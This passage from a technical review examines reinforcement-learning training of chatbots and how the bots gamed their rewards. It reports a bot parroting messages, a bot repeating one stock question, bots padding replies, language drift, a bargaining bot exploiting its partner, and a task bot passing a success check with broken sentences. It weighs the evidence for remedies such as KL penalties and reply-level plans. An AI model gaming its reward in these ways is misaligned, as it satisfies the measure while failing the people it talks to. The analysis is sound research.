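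Li and colleagues also noticed that their bot sometimes moved to a less relevant topic, as we would expect from the boats example. They didn't count how often this happened or check whether the re-ranked bot did it less, so the link between these topic changes and the information flow score is plausible but unproven.

The bot's habit of ending on a question is harder to call gaming, because its designers wanted replies that invite an answer. But in one printed conversation, "What made you think so?" drew the reply "I don't know what you are talking about", the kind of answer the reward was meant to prevent. The habit becomes gaming when a bot asks questions regardless of what the other person has said. The bot mostly doesn't do this in the printed samples, though it comes close when it answers "What's your full name?" with "What's yours?"

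### A bot that repeated the message

Li and colleagues didn't report any copying, but a later bot did copy messages. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a Transformer on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, then tried to make its replies less bland. In one attempt they used policy-gradient training with a single reward, the backward model's probability of the message given the reply. The reward rose steadily, but the bot tended to end up repeating whatever message it received. They called this a "parroting model".

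They suggested that Transformers are so powerful that they can get trapped in a local optimum, a solution that beats all similar ones but isn't necessarily the best overall. This may put too much blame on the network. The reward is a probability, so it can't go above 1, and they themselves noted that copying maximized the mutual information. By that measure, the bot had found a very good solution to the problem it was given.

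They also observed that recurrent networks, the older design that processes text one word at a time, hadn't behaved this way. They were following the method in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018), which used the backward reward as only one of several training signals. Another network pushed the bot towards replies that resembled human ones, and a small share of the maximum-likelihood loss kept training stable.

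The 2018 bot also squeezed each message into a single list of numbers before replying, which makes word-for-word copying harder, whereas a Transformer can look back at every word of the message. The 2019 attempt used a different network and apparently dropped the other training signals, so we can't tell from it which change led to the copying. Zhang, Sun and colleagues left training with such restraints to future work.

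The same backward model was useful when they used it only to re-rank replies. For each message, they drew 16 replies from the ordinary bot and kept the one that made the message most probable. Three judges per message compared these replies with the ordinary bot's on 2,000 messages.

| Question | Re-ranked bot preferred | Ordinary bot preferred | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more relevant? | 52% | 40% | 9% |
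| Which is more informative? | 54% | 41% | 4% |
| Which is more likely to come from a person? | 54% | 41% | 5% |

Re-ranking can choose a copy of the message only if one is already among the ordinary bot's 16 replies, which is probably rare. Reinforcement learning can make copies more common with each update. A score that works decently for choosing between ordinary replies can therefore still be a bad one to maximize.

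### Five rewards and two ways of training

Saleh and colleagues provide the best evidence on how gaming affects people's opinion of a bot. They used two methods to train bots on the same five rewards, then recruited 100 crowdworkers to chat with them. The rewards score only the bot's own reply, although two compare it with other turns.

| Reward | How a reply gains or loses points | Weight when combined |
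|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Gains if a trained detector links it with positive emojis | 0.15 |
| Question | Gains if it has both a question word and a question mark | 0.25 |
| Repetition | Loses for words the bot used in earlier turns, except very common words and question words | 0.50 |
| Similarity | Gains for being close in meaning to the other speaker's message | 0.05 |
| Toxicity | Loses in proportion to a classifier's estimate that it is toxic | 0.05 |

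The bot was first trained by maximum likelihood on 109,000 conversations from a casual chat forum on Reddit. It then practised with a fixed copy of itself. Each conversation began with a sentence from the data, and then the bot and its copy took three turns each. The program rescaled every reward to average zero, which serves roughly as a baseline.

The starting bot writes a reply in four steps:

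1. One network reads the latest message.
2. A second network, which updates once per turn, keeps track of the conversation.
3. From the second network's output, the program computes the mean and variance of a normal distribution and draws a list of 600 numbers from it at random. This list is called z.
4. A third network writes the reply word by word, using z and the summary of the conversation.

The list z works as a rough plan for the whole reply, chosen before the first word. A different z can lead to a quite different reply to the same message.

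Saleh and colleagues' first training method was word-level REINFORCE, as in the 2016 work. They compared it with a method of their own, variational hierarchical reinforcement learning (VHRL), which also treats the draw of z as an action. If s is the conversation so far, y the reply and R the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less, VHRL minimizes

−[ α R log p(z|s) + β R log p(y|z, s) ]

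The first term makes a plan more likely if it led to high rewards, and the second does the same for the words. The constants α and β weight the two terms. Saleh and colleagues used the same rewards for both.

To see what the first term does, suppose one of the 600 numbers in z has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the program draws 0.8. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is the draw minus the mean, divided by the variance, so here it is 0.8. If R is 0.5, α is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the mean moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 towards the draw. If R is −0.5, it moves 0.04 away. The program makes the same kind of update to the means and variances of all 600 numbers.

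The idea was to help with credit assignment. A reply can have up to 30 words but has only one plan. If a reply repeats something from three turns ago, it makes more sense to discourage the plan than to make each word in the reply less likely.

The learning curves partly support this. The two methods did equally well on sentiment and toxicity, which depend a lot on single words. VHRL did better on repetition and similarity, which depend more on the whole sentence. At least one reward worked as intended. The starting bot swore in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test messages, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two thirds.

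### One repeated question

REINFORCE scored higher than VHRL on the question reward because its bot quickly learned to repeat a single question. A fixed question earns full marks on every turn, and there is no penalty for repetition when the question reward is used alone. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) had already described its own question reward as easy to exploit after one of its bots asked a question on every turn.

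The crowdworkers had to chat with each bot for at least three turns and could continue for as long as they liked. They rated each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and contingency (how much its replies depended on what the crowdworker had said).

| Single reward | REINFORCE, total rating | VHRL, total rating | REINFORCE, chat length | VHRL, chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 | 12.36 | 11.56 |
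| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 | 11.02 | 11.12 |
| Toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 | 10.74 | 11.32 |
| Repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 | 11.52 | 10.66 |
| Question | 9.80 | 14.14 | 12.98 | 11.68 |

The question reward produced both the worst-rated bot, trained with REINFORCE, and the best-rated one, trained with VHRL. They differed most in diversity, where the REINFORCE bot scored 2.45 and the VHRL bot 4.47. In a printed chat, the VHRL bot asks stock questions, but they aren't all the same. It asks what the person does for fun, what they like to do in life and what kind of music they listen to.

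The totals in this table should be the sums of the four ratings, but they are all too low. The question bots' ratings add up to 11.23 and 15.48, not 9.80 and 14.14, and the other totals are off by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The gap between the two question bots is just over 4 points with either set of totals, so the main finding still holds.

People also had their longest chats with the bot they rated lowest. Saleh and colleagues treated chat length as a sign of engagement, but this result suggests it can be a poor one. A person may keep answering out of politeness, or to see whether the bot will ask a different question.

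Earning more of a reward evidently made some bots better and others worse. VHRL, which trains at the utterance level, had the advantage on the question reward, but possibly because it was worse at maximizing that reward and so never reached the single repeated question. This result therefore doesn't show that utterance-level training prevents gaming. On similarity, VHRL raised the score more, but people rated its bot lower, even on contingency (2.22 against 2.73), which a similarity reward might be expected to improve. On repetition, VHRL both earned more reward and got better ratings.

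Results are also mixed for bots that carry out tasks, such as booking a restaurant. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) reports that training on whole-utterance actions worked better than word-level training and didn't lead to incomprehensible language. But *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* (2022) describes a scoring loophole that gets worse with continuous plans, the kind VHRL uses. The success score checked whether a reply contained certain pieces of information, so a long and possibly incoherent reply was more likely to pass. With a continuous plan, the bot could also pass with replies unlike anything in its training data.

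In the chats printed by Saleh and colleagues, two VHRL bots trained with different rewards begin their replies the same way. The one trained for positive sentiment answers "hello!" with "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a great time!" The one trained against toxicity answers "you're an idiot" with "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me." A harmless sentence about a sunroom can safely earn either reward, whatever the other person says. But both bots started from the same network, so they may have inherited the phrase from it, and a few printed chats can't show how often it came up.

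### Are combined rewards harder to exploit?

Saleh and colleagues argued that a reward becomes harder to exploit when it combines several goals that sometimes conflict. They trained new bots on all five rewards together, using the weights given above, and had people rate the bots in the same way as before. The Transformer and the starting bot in the table were trained without reinforcement learning. The "separate updates" version of VHRL alternated between training the plans and training the words.

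| Bot | Total rating | Diversity | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL, separate updates | 12.24 | 3.61 | 12.14 |
| Transformer | 12.36 | 3.23 | 11.28 |
| REINFORCE | 13.84 | 3.67 | 11.60 |
| Starting bot | 14.27 | 4.43 | 10.94 |
| VHRL | 14.49 | 4.26 | 12.84 |

VHRL beat the bot it started from by 0.22 points on a scale from 4 to 28, or about 0.06 points per question. It scored slightly higher on quality, fluency and contingency, and slightly lower on diversity.

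Saleh and colleagues gave no margins of error for these ratings, but Jaques and colleagues did for a very similar test on the same website. The totals in that test, which added up five ratings instead of four, had margins of about 1.4 to 2.0 points. Even if Saleh and colleagues' margins were only half as wide, both 0.22 and the 0.43 points by which REINFORCE fell short of the starting bot would be well within them.

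The evidence that VHRL improved the quality of conversation is therefore weak. It better supports the more modest claim that VHRL improved the scores it was trained on without making people like the bot noticeably less. The longer chats add little evidence of quality, because the bot that repeated one question had even longer ones.

The ratings fit the idea that combining rewards reduces gaming. The REINFORCE bot's total rating was 9.80 with the question reward alone (11.23 if the ratings are added up again) and 13.84 with all five rewards. But half the weight in the combined reward goes to avoiding repetition, which directly penalizes asking the same question again. The improvement may come from that one penalty, so it may be weak evidence that combining rewards helps in general. The 2016 reward was also a combination, and that bot still kept repeating the same exchanges about names and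 ages.

The combined reward also has a loophole, at least in theory. The repetition penalty ignores question words and very common words, and "how are you?" contains nothing else. A bot that said it on every turn would get the full question reward and no repetition penalty. It would probably score reasonably well on toxicity too. Saleh and colleagues didn't report a bot that did this, so training may never have produced the behavior, or the other rewards may have outweighed it.

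A later experiment shows how misleading it can be when training fails to find a loophole. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to attack six automatic scores for chat. Most of the scores came from networks that other researchers had trained to stand in for human judges. Deriu and colleagues trained an existing chatbot, Blenderbot, to maximize each score on three sets of conversations, repeated every run ten times and examined the run with the highest score.

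The bots copied parts of the conversation, gave one fixed reply to everything, or filled words from the conversation into a template. Several of the fixed replies were stock questions. One bot trained on everyday conversations between strangers always asked about the other person's job and hobbies in the same words. This reply scored 0.933 on the measure used to train the bot, compared with 0.844 for the original Blenderbot and 0.951 for replies written by people.

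One of the six scores combined two others and seemed harder to game. On two of the three sets, the best strategy found through training scored lower than human replies. But Deriu and colleagues also tried copying the conversation, without any training.

| Conversations | Human replies | Best strategy found by training | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue | 7.90 | 7.09 | 9.43 |
| Emotional situations | 7.61 | 7.24 | 9.62 |
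| Strangers with personas | 7.51 | 7.54 | 8.93 |

Copying scored far higher than the human replies on all three sets. Combining the two scores had made the loophole harder to find through reinforcement learning, but had not closed it.

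## Could the bots be kept close to human language?

Reinforcement learning can damage the English a chatbot learned from maximum-likelihood training, a problem researchers call language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes three forms. In structural drift, the bot loses grammar, so "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?" In semantic drift, words change their meaning, as when one system wrote "an old teaching" for an old man. In functional drift, the bot's actions stop matching its words, as when it agrees to one deal and then carries out another.

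Two bots that practise together can drift from human language without losing reward, as long as each still responds to the other in the right way. Lewis and colleagues kept one of their bargaining bots fixed to prevent this. After every four reinforcement learning updates to the other bot, they gave it one maximum-likelihood update on human dialogues. Its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. But the trained bots tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the fixed bot than on people.

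Mixing in human dialogues is a fairly loose constraint, because it pulls the bot towards human replies without measuring how far the bot has moved. Other researchers tried two tighter constraints. A KL penalty lowers the bot's reward as it moves away from the model it started as. The other method uses reinforcement learning only to choose the kind of reply, such as a question or an agreement, and leaves the wording to a network trained on human conversation.

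### How the KL penalty works

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) took the penalty from control theory and applied it to networks that wrote melodies and molecules. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues used it on chatbots. Throughout training, they compared the policy with a fixed copy of the original model.

Let p(y|s) be the probability that the original model gives reply y after conversation s, and π(y|s) the probability that the policy gives it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

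KL = Σ π(y|s) [ log π(y|s) − log p(y|s) ]

The sum runs over all possible replies. It is zero if the two models agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on replies that the original model rarely gives. Training maximizes

(average reward) / c − KL

where c is a constant that sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's own replies, so it can go inside the same average as the reward:

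average of [ r(y)/c + log p(y|s) − log π(y|s) ]

The term log p(y|s) favours replies that are probable under the original model, which keeps the bot's language realistic. The term −log π(y|s) is large when the policy gives a reply a small probability. Its average is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, so this term favours using many different replies.

The penalty can be split into one part for each word, so it shows where in a reply the bot went wrong, which a single reward for the whole reply cannot do.

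The following example uses three replies to "How old are you?" and invented rewards, with c = 2. The last three columns give the best possible policy under each objective.

| Reply | Reward | Original model | Reward only | Reward and log p | Reward, log p and −log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know what you are talking about." | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| "I'm 16." | 1 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
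| "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" | 2 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 19% |

With the reward alone, the best policy always gives the reply with the highest reward. Adding log p makes "I'm 16." the highest-scoring reply, at 0.5 − 0.92 = −0.42, compared with 1 − 2.30 = −1.30 for the longer reply. But the best policy still gives only one reply, and it uses all three only when the entropy term is added as well.

The last column comes from a formula for the best policy, which multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward:

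π*(y|s) = p(y|s) e^(r(y)/c) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r/c + log p = log Z + log π*. Substituting this into the objective leaves log Z minus the KL divergence between π and π*. This difference is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. With c = 0.5, the reward would count four times as much, and the three probabilities would be 6%, 33% and 61%.

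The formula also shows that the penalty is better at preventing broken English than fluent repetition. A bot that always gives the same reply receives a penalty of −log p each time, where p is the probability that the original model would give that reply. If the original model would give it once in a million times, the penalty is 13.8, so gibberish is heavily penalised. If the reply is a stock question that the original model asks 5% of the time, the penalty is only 3.0. It doesn't rise when the bot repeats the question on the next turn, unless the original model tends to avoid repeating questions.

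### The term missing from the 2016 reward

The 2016 reward already included the log p term, divided by the length of the reply, as the forward part of its coherence score, (1/N_y) log p(y|z, x). It had no term corresponding to −log π.

Dividing the forward score by reply length weakens the restraint. If a ten-word reply contains one word with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that word lowers the score by 0.92, or 0.46 after weighting. If the bot always used that word at that point, the KL penalty for it would be the full 9.2.

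Without the entropy term, training does not encourage varied replies. *Sequence Tutor* describes adding log p to the reward as the simplest approach, and notes that the best policy is then deterministic, as in the fifth column of the table. The best policy under the 2016 objective is also deterministic, so if training had fully succeeded, the bot would have had one fixed reply for each pair of preceding turns.

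Even so, the 2016 training didn't have to make the bot less varied overall, because each message could have a different best reply. Li and colleagues measured more variety than in the re-ranked bot, and their training was probably far from the optimum. But their reward did nothing to stop the bot from settling on one reply in a given situation. A bot that keeps several replies in use could by chance escape a loop like the one about names and ages.

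### Learning from recorded chats

For their 2019 study, Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They then trained new bots on these recordings alone, so they could test each bot before releasing it. A bot that learns directly from strangers can pick up offensive language.

The reward was a weighted sum of seven hand-written scores, with weights between 0.12 and 0.16. Five of them measured how the user reacted:

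- the sentiment of the user's messages, according to a network trained to predict emojis
- whether that sentiment improved during the conversation
- the number of words the user typed
- the length of the conversation
- laughter, counted as the number of times the user typed "ha"

Another score rewarded replies close in meaning to the user's message. The last score gave the bot half a point each for using a question word and a question mark.

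The bots learned by Q-learning, with each possible next word as an action. This is risky with recorded data because the recordings cover only a tiny part of what a bot could say. Many of the network's estimates of future reward are therefore little more than guesses, and picking the highest estimate tends to select guesses that are too high. A bot that learns only from recordings can't discover these mistakes by talking to people.

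Jaques and colleagues compared six bots to test ways of dealing with this. Batch Q used plain Q-learning with no penalty. A more cautious version made five estimates for each word and used the lowest. A third bot, DBCQ, drew candidate words from the original model and chose the one with the highest estimate. The remaining three had the KL penalty with c = 2. One used ordinary Q-learning, and two used Ψ-learning, which replaces the highest estimate with a softer average. One of the Ψ-learning bots measured its departure from an average of several original models instead of one.

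Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the bots for at least three turns each and gave 718 sets of ratings on a scale of 1 to 7. The totals are shown with 95% margins.

| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBCQ | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 10.58 ± 1.55 |
| Batch Q | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.58 | 11.91 ± 1.58 |
| Batch Q, cautious | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.98 | 2.34 | 11.07 ± 1.82 |
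| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 | 2.56 | 13.98 ± 1.81 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 3.47 | 14.67 ± 1.82 |
| KL penalty, Ψ, averaged models | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 2.89 | 14.44 ± 1.96 |

(Batch Q's five ratings add up to 10.92, not the printed 11.91, which would make its result slightly worse.)

The bots with the penalty did significantly better than those without it. Batch Q asked a question on every turn and filled every reply to the limit of 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks), with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The KL bots wrote plausible English that was unusually cheerful and polite, and one greeted a user by saying it was happy the user wasn't alone. DBCQ's fairly high diversity rating came from nearly random text.

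Jaques and colleagues saw Batch Q's behaviour as exploiting the reward. That fits its questions, but none of the seven scores rewards the bot for long replies, so the padding may instead come from the unreliable estimates. The penalty helps with both problems because it also keeps the bot close to the kind of language that the recordings cover. The test therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from preventing reward gaming.

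### Worse than the original model

The 2019 ratings table leaves out the original model. According to a footnote, the trained bots scored higher than the original on the reward, which measured users' reactions, but did not get better quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues thought their rewards didn't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

The footnote understates the problem. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reprints these ratings in an appendix with a row for the original model. That model's total was 18.59 ± 1.76, almost 4 points above the best trained bot. It scored higher on four of the five questions and slightly lower on empathy (3.45 against 3.47). The penalty had prevented much of the damage from reinforcement learning, but the bot would still have been better without this training.

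The 2020 study tried to do better with more data and different rewards. It used 45,179 pairs, after filtering out profanity, one-character messages and invalid inputs. The researchers computed 30 candidate scores for each of the bots' earlier replies and checked which were higher for replies that users had voted up. They kept eight, dropped conversation length because it didn't pass this test, and added two penalties for repetition. The original model was a plainer network than the 2019 model, without the extra training in sentiment and meaning.

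Eighty crowdworkers gave 600 sets of ratings, this time after at least six turns. Batch Q scored 8.70, the two KL bots 12.18 and 11.30, and the original model 16.03. With margins of 1.0 to 1.9 points, the gaps between Batch Q and the KL bots, and between the KL bots and the original, are too large to be chance. Users showed more positive sentiment and laughed more with the KL bots than with the original, so the training raised part of what it was meant to raise, but users didn't rate the conversations as better.

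Diversity fell the most, from 4.05 for the original model to 2.65 and 2.30 for the KL bots. The trained bots repeated themselves more, even though the reward penalized repetition and the entropy term favoured variety. The researchers suggested that, with limited data, the bots had narrowed their replies to the few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in the recordings. The entropy term also has a limited effect because it favours several possible replies at each point in a conversation, and those can be the same few replies at every point.

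Both studies also trained bots on one reward at a time, using Ψ-learning and the penalty. The table gives the total ratings.

| Reward | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Bot's questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Words typed by the user | 13.70 | not tested |
| Improvement in the user's sentiment | 13.60 | not tested |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | not tested |
| User's votes on single replies | 13.00 | 14.53 |
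| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Similar meaning to the user's message | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Little repetition by the bot | not tested | 15.48 |
| Words shared with the user's message | not tested | 14.60 |
| Bot's own sentiment | not tested | 12.05 |
| Combined reward | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| No reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |

The reward for user sentiment ranked first in 2019, and the reward for avoiding repetition ranked first in 2020. Most of the differences between rewards ranked next to each other are well within the margins of error of 1.4 to 2.3 points. Jaques and colleagues argued that users' votes made a poor reward because people rarely voted. The 2019 ranking supports this, but in 2020 the bot trained on votes scored about the same as the one trained on sentiment.

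In 2020, as in Shin and colleagues' smaller test, the reward for the user's sentiment did better than the reward for the bot's own, though this difference is also within the margins of error.

All eight single-reward bots in 2020 scored higher than the Ψ-learning bot trained on the combined reward. Some of the gaps are small, but the pattern is some evidence against the idea that combining rewards makes them safer. Perhaps the combination gave the bot more ways to earn reward while lowering quality. The weights may also have been bad, since the researchers tried only three sets and chose between them by hand.

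A stronger penalty than the c = 2 used in both studies might also have helped. As c increases, the best policy moves back towards the original model, which people preferred. Some value of c could produce a trained bot that beats the original, but neither study reports searching for one.

### From chatbots to human preferences

The penalty stayed in use longer than these rewards did. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on a reward learned from people's choices between texts. They credited the penalty to *Sequence Tutor* and the 2019 chatbot study. Their reward was r − β log(π/ρ), where ρ is the original model. Multiplying the chatbot objective by c gives the same formula, with c in place of β. They also argued that a learned reward is reliable only for texts like those people have judged,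 so the policy shouldn't move too far from them. Even with the penalty, their news summarizer copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, perhaps because the people who judged its summaries used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

### Choosing only the kind of reply

Another approach is to stop reinforcement learning from choosing the words. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Modeling Chit-Chat Dialog With Discrete Attributes*, Sankar and Ravi (2019) used it to choose only a dialogue act, a label such as "yes-no question", "agree" or "apology". The 2018 work on dialogue acts had used a similar policy. Sankar and Ravi's reasons included language drift and the difficulty of choosing among thousands of words at every step.

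Their bot writes a reply in three steps:

1. It reads the conversation and the dialogue acts of the earlier turns.
2. It predicts the dialogue acts of the next reply.
3. A separate network, the decoder, writes the reply from the conversation and the predicted acts.

They took labels for the ten most common acts from each of two collections that people had annotated, one of telephone conversations and one of chats about booking holidays, and trained classifiers to apply them to up to two million film dialogues. The classifiers were right only about 70% of the time, but the labels still helped a little, lowering perplexity from 67.3 to 65.0 when both sets were used.

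After this ordinary training, they used REINFORCE to adjust the choice of acts. With ten acts from each collection, the policy chose once per reply from roughly 100 combinations, whereas a policy over words would have chosen from 25,000 words at every step.

The reward was the 2016 ease-of-answering score. Sankar and Ravi printed it as

R = (1/|S|) Σ (1/N_s) log P(s | conversation)

where S is the set of dull replies, N_s is again the length of s, and the conversation includes the bot's new reply. The minus sign is missing. Read literally, the formula gives the highest reward to replies that are most likely to get a dull answer. The text describes the score correctly as a negative log-likelihood, and the results suggest that the program also had the right sign.

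Reinforcement learning can still affect the wording indirectly, because the policy includes the networks that read the conversation, and the decoder depends on their output. Sankar and Ravi added a penalty for moving the network's weights away from the values they had after ordinary training. This serves a similar purpose to the KL penalty, but it measures changes in the weights rather than changes in what the bot is likely to write.

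The bot became less dull. Before reinforcement learning, eight stock phrases, including "i dont understand why" and "i dont know how", made up about 56% of its replies, or slightly less if some replies contained two of them. Afterwards the figure was 15%. Some phrases outside the list used in the reward also became rarer, which gives some indirect support to the 2016 work's claim that a short list can stand for many dull replies. But "i have no idea" rose from 3.3% to 4.3%. Distinct-1 rose from 0.005 to 0.011 and distinct-2 from 0.018 to 0.033.

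For the human evaluation, three judges compared replies to 200 messages. The percentages appear to be shares of the 600 individual votes.

| Comparison | Question | Won | Lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With acts against plain model | More diverse or interesting | 42.0% | 24.2% | 33.8% |
| With acts against plain model | More relevant | 40.2% | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| After reinforcement learning against before | More diverse or interesting | 54.7% | 28.5% | 16.8% |
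| After reinforcement learning against before | More relevant | 43.3% | 26.6% | 30.1% |

Reinforcement learning probably did improve both diversity and relevance. For the last comparison, the sign test used earlier for the 2016 votes gives a z of 7.0 on diversity and 4.9 on relevance. Even if the three judges had always agreed, leaving effectively 200 votes, the values would be 4.1 and 2.8. Adding the acts without reinforcement learning made replies more diverse, but the difference in relevance (z = 0.9) could easily be chance.

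This result for single replies is better than the 2016 bot's, but the baseline was easier to beat. Li and colleagues compared their bot with a re-ranked one, while Sankar and Ravi's baseline gave stock replies more than half the time. Almost any specific reply may look more relevant than "i dont know what i was thinking about it". The trained bot could still give irrelevant replies. When someone complained that nobody had brought any cake, it answered "i cant wait to see you in the city."

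Sankar and Ravi didn't train a bot word by word on the same reward, so their results don't show that restricting the choice to dialogue acts kept the language intact. They also tested only single replies and didn't report which acts the policy chose most often. These gaps matter because a bot that always asked a question would be tiresome to talk to, even if its grammar stayed intact.

### Plans without labels

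*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* makes the direct comparison, though for bots that carry out tasks. Before writing a reply, its bots choose a code of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values, and a decoder turns the code into words. The codes are called latent actions because the bots learn these categories of reply themselves instead of using labels that people designed. During reinforcement learning, this method changes only the choice of code and keeps the decoder fixed, whereas VHRL also trained the words.

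One test used Lewis and colleagues' bargaining game. The table compares the method with word-level training, in which one maximum-likelihood update followed every four reinforcement learning updates, as in the original work. All scores come from games against a simulated partner.

| Bot | Perplexity | Score | Different replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before | 5.23 | 3.75 | 109 |
| Word-level, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 5 |
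| Latent actions, before | 5.35 | 2.65 | 58 |
| Latent actions, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 202 |

The word-level bot scored slightly higher, but it used only five different replies across all the test games. It had learned that the simulated partner would give in if asked for the hat and the ball several times. Mixing in human dialogues hadn't prevented this. The bot with latent actions scored nearly as well with 202 different replies and used several strategies, such as asking what the partner wanted.

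In the other test, the bots gave travel and restaurant information, and no human dialogues were mixed into the word-level bot's reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the success rate to about 79%. The word-level bot reached this rate by listing train numbers and places in broken sentences, which was enough to count as success under the scoring program. Its perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11, and its BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4. Mixing in one maximum-likelihood update for every 100 reinforcement learning updates improved the language but limited the reward.

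With latent actions, perplexity rose only from 4.05 to 5.22, but BLEU still fell from 19.1 to 12.8. The language can change even when the decoder is fixed, because the policy can learn to choose codes that were rare in ordinary training. This was a bigger problem when the latent actions were lists of continuous numbers instead of symbols. Training was then unstable, possibly because the policy could choose values unlike any the decoder had been trained on.

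These large differences make a good case for separating the choice of reply from its wording. But the tasks have a clear measure of success, which chit-chat lacks, and no people talked to the bots or rated them.

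## Did people who talked to the bots find them better?

The judges in the 2016 test read the bots' output but never talked to a bot. Two years later, Can Xu, Wei Wu and Yu Wu rebuilt the 2016 method and had people chat with the resulting bot for *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*. The bot was a baseline for their own system, so they had little reason to tune it carefully.

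### The 2016 method on a Chinese forum

Xu and colleagues collected 30 million two-person conversations from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum similar to Reddit, and trained their bots on 9 million of them. They rebuilt the 2016 bot by finishing a partial version of the program that was available online. They also wrote a new list of eight dull replies based on what was common in their data, including "I do not know", "OK" and "Are you a man or a woman?"

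In their own system, a policy network first chooses one of seven dialogue acts, and a generator then writes the reply from that act and the last two turns. Three of the acts keep to the current topic with a statement, a question or an answer, three do the same but switch to a new topic, and the last covers greetings, thanks and so on. For example, if someone says they plan to visit Tokyo this summer, asking where they will stay keeps to the topic, while asking when their vacation starts switches it.

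Three native speakers used these acts to label 500 conversations. Conversations with at least one change of topic averaged 8.4 turns, compared with 7 for the rest. This is weak evidence that changing the topic keeps people talking, because a longer conversation also gives the topic more chances to change.

During reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues froze the generator and trained only the choice of act. For each act, the program simulated ten ways the conversation could continue and computed

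reward = 0.67 × (average length) + 0.33 × (average relevance)

A simulated conversation ended when its turns became nearly identical, or after 20 turns. A network scored relevance by estimating the probability that a reply belongs to its context, so the score can't exceed 1. Unless the scores were rescaled, each extra turn added 0.67 to the reward, twice the most that relevance could add.

For the reading test, three native speakers graded each bot's replies to 1,000 conversations. A reply got 0 if it was senseless, irrelevant or ungrammatical, 1 if it was usable but not very informative, and 2 if it was also informative and interesting. The last column is the average grade, calculated from the other three columns.

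| Bot | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence-to-sequence model | 47.8% | 47.8% | 4.4% | 0.57 |
| Rebuilt 2016 bot | 39.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 0.75 |
| Latent-variable model | 34.9% | 47.1% | 18.0% | 0.83 |
| Dialogue acts, before reinforcement learning | 27.9% | 47.5% | 24.4% | 0.96 |
| Dialogue acts, after reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 38.6% | 27.3% | 0.93 |

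This is a good result for the 2016 method. The rebuilt bot gave fewer senseless replies than the plain model and three times as many top-graded replies. The drop in senseless replies is nearly four standard errors, even counting the three judges' grades as one, so it is very unlikely to be chance. In the original test, the bot's single replies were no better than the baseline's, but that baseline was a re-ranked bot, which is harder to beat than the plain model.

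The latent-variable model, which used no reinforcement learning, did somewhat better still. It uses a randomly drawn plan to shape each reply, the same basic design as the bot that Saleh and colleagues later started from. So a better network helped more than the 2016 rewards did, at least in this reimplementation.

Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on the dialogue-act bot. It raised the share of the best replies from 24.4% to 27.3%, but also the share of senseless ones from 27.9% to 34.1%. The evidence is stronger for the increase in senseless replies, which is about three standard errors, than for the increase in the best replies, which is about one and a half. Xu and colleagues explained that the training encouraged the bot to change topic, sometimes making its replies less relevant, as we would expect from a reward that gives so much weight to the number of turns.

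### Longer chats with people

In the chat test, five native speakers each held 100 conversations with each of three bots, without knowing which bot they were talking to. All three bots opened with the same set of messages from the test data. A chat ended when the tester thought it couldn't continue or when the bot gave nearly the same reply twice in a row.

| Bot | Turns with a copy of itself | Turns with a person |
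|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2016 bot | 4.36 | 4.54 |
| Dialogue acts, before reinforcement learning | 7.36 | 5.24 |
| Dialogue acts, after reinforcement learning | 7.87 | 5.58 |

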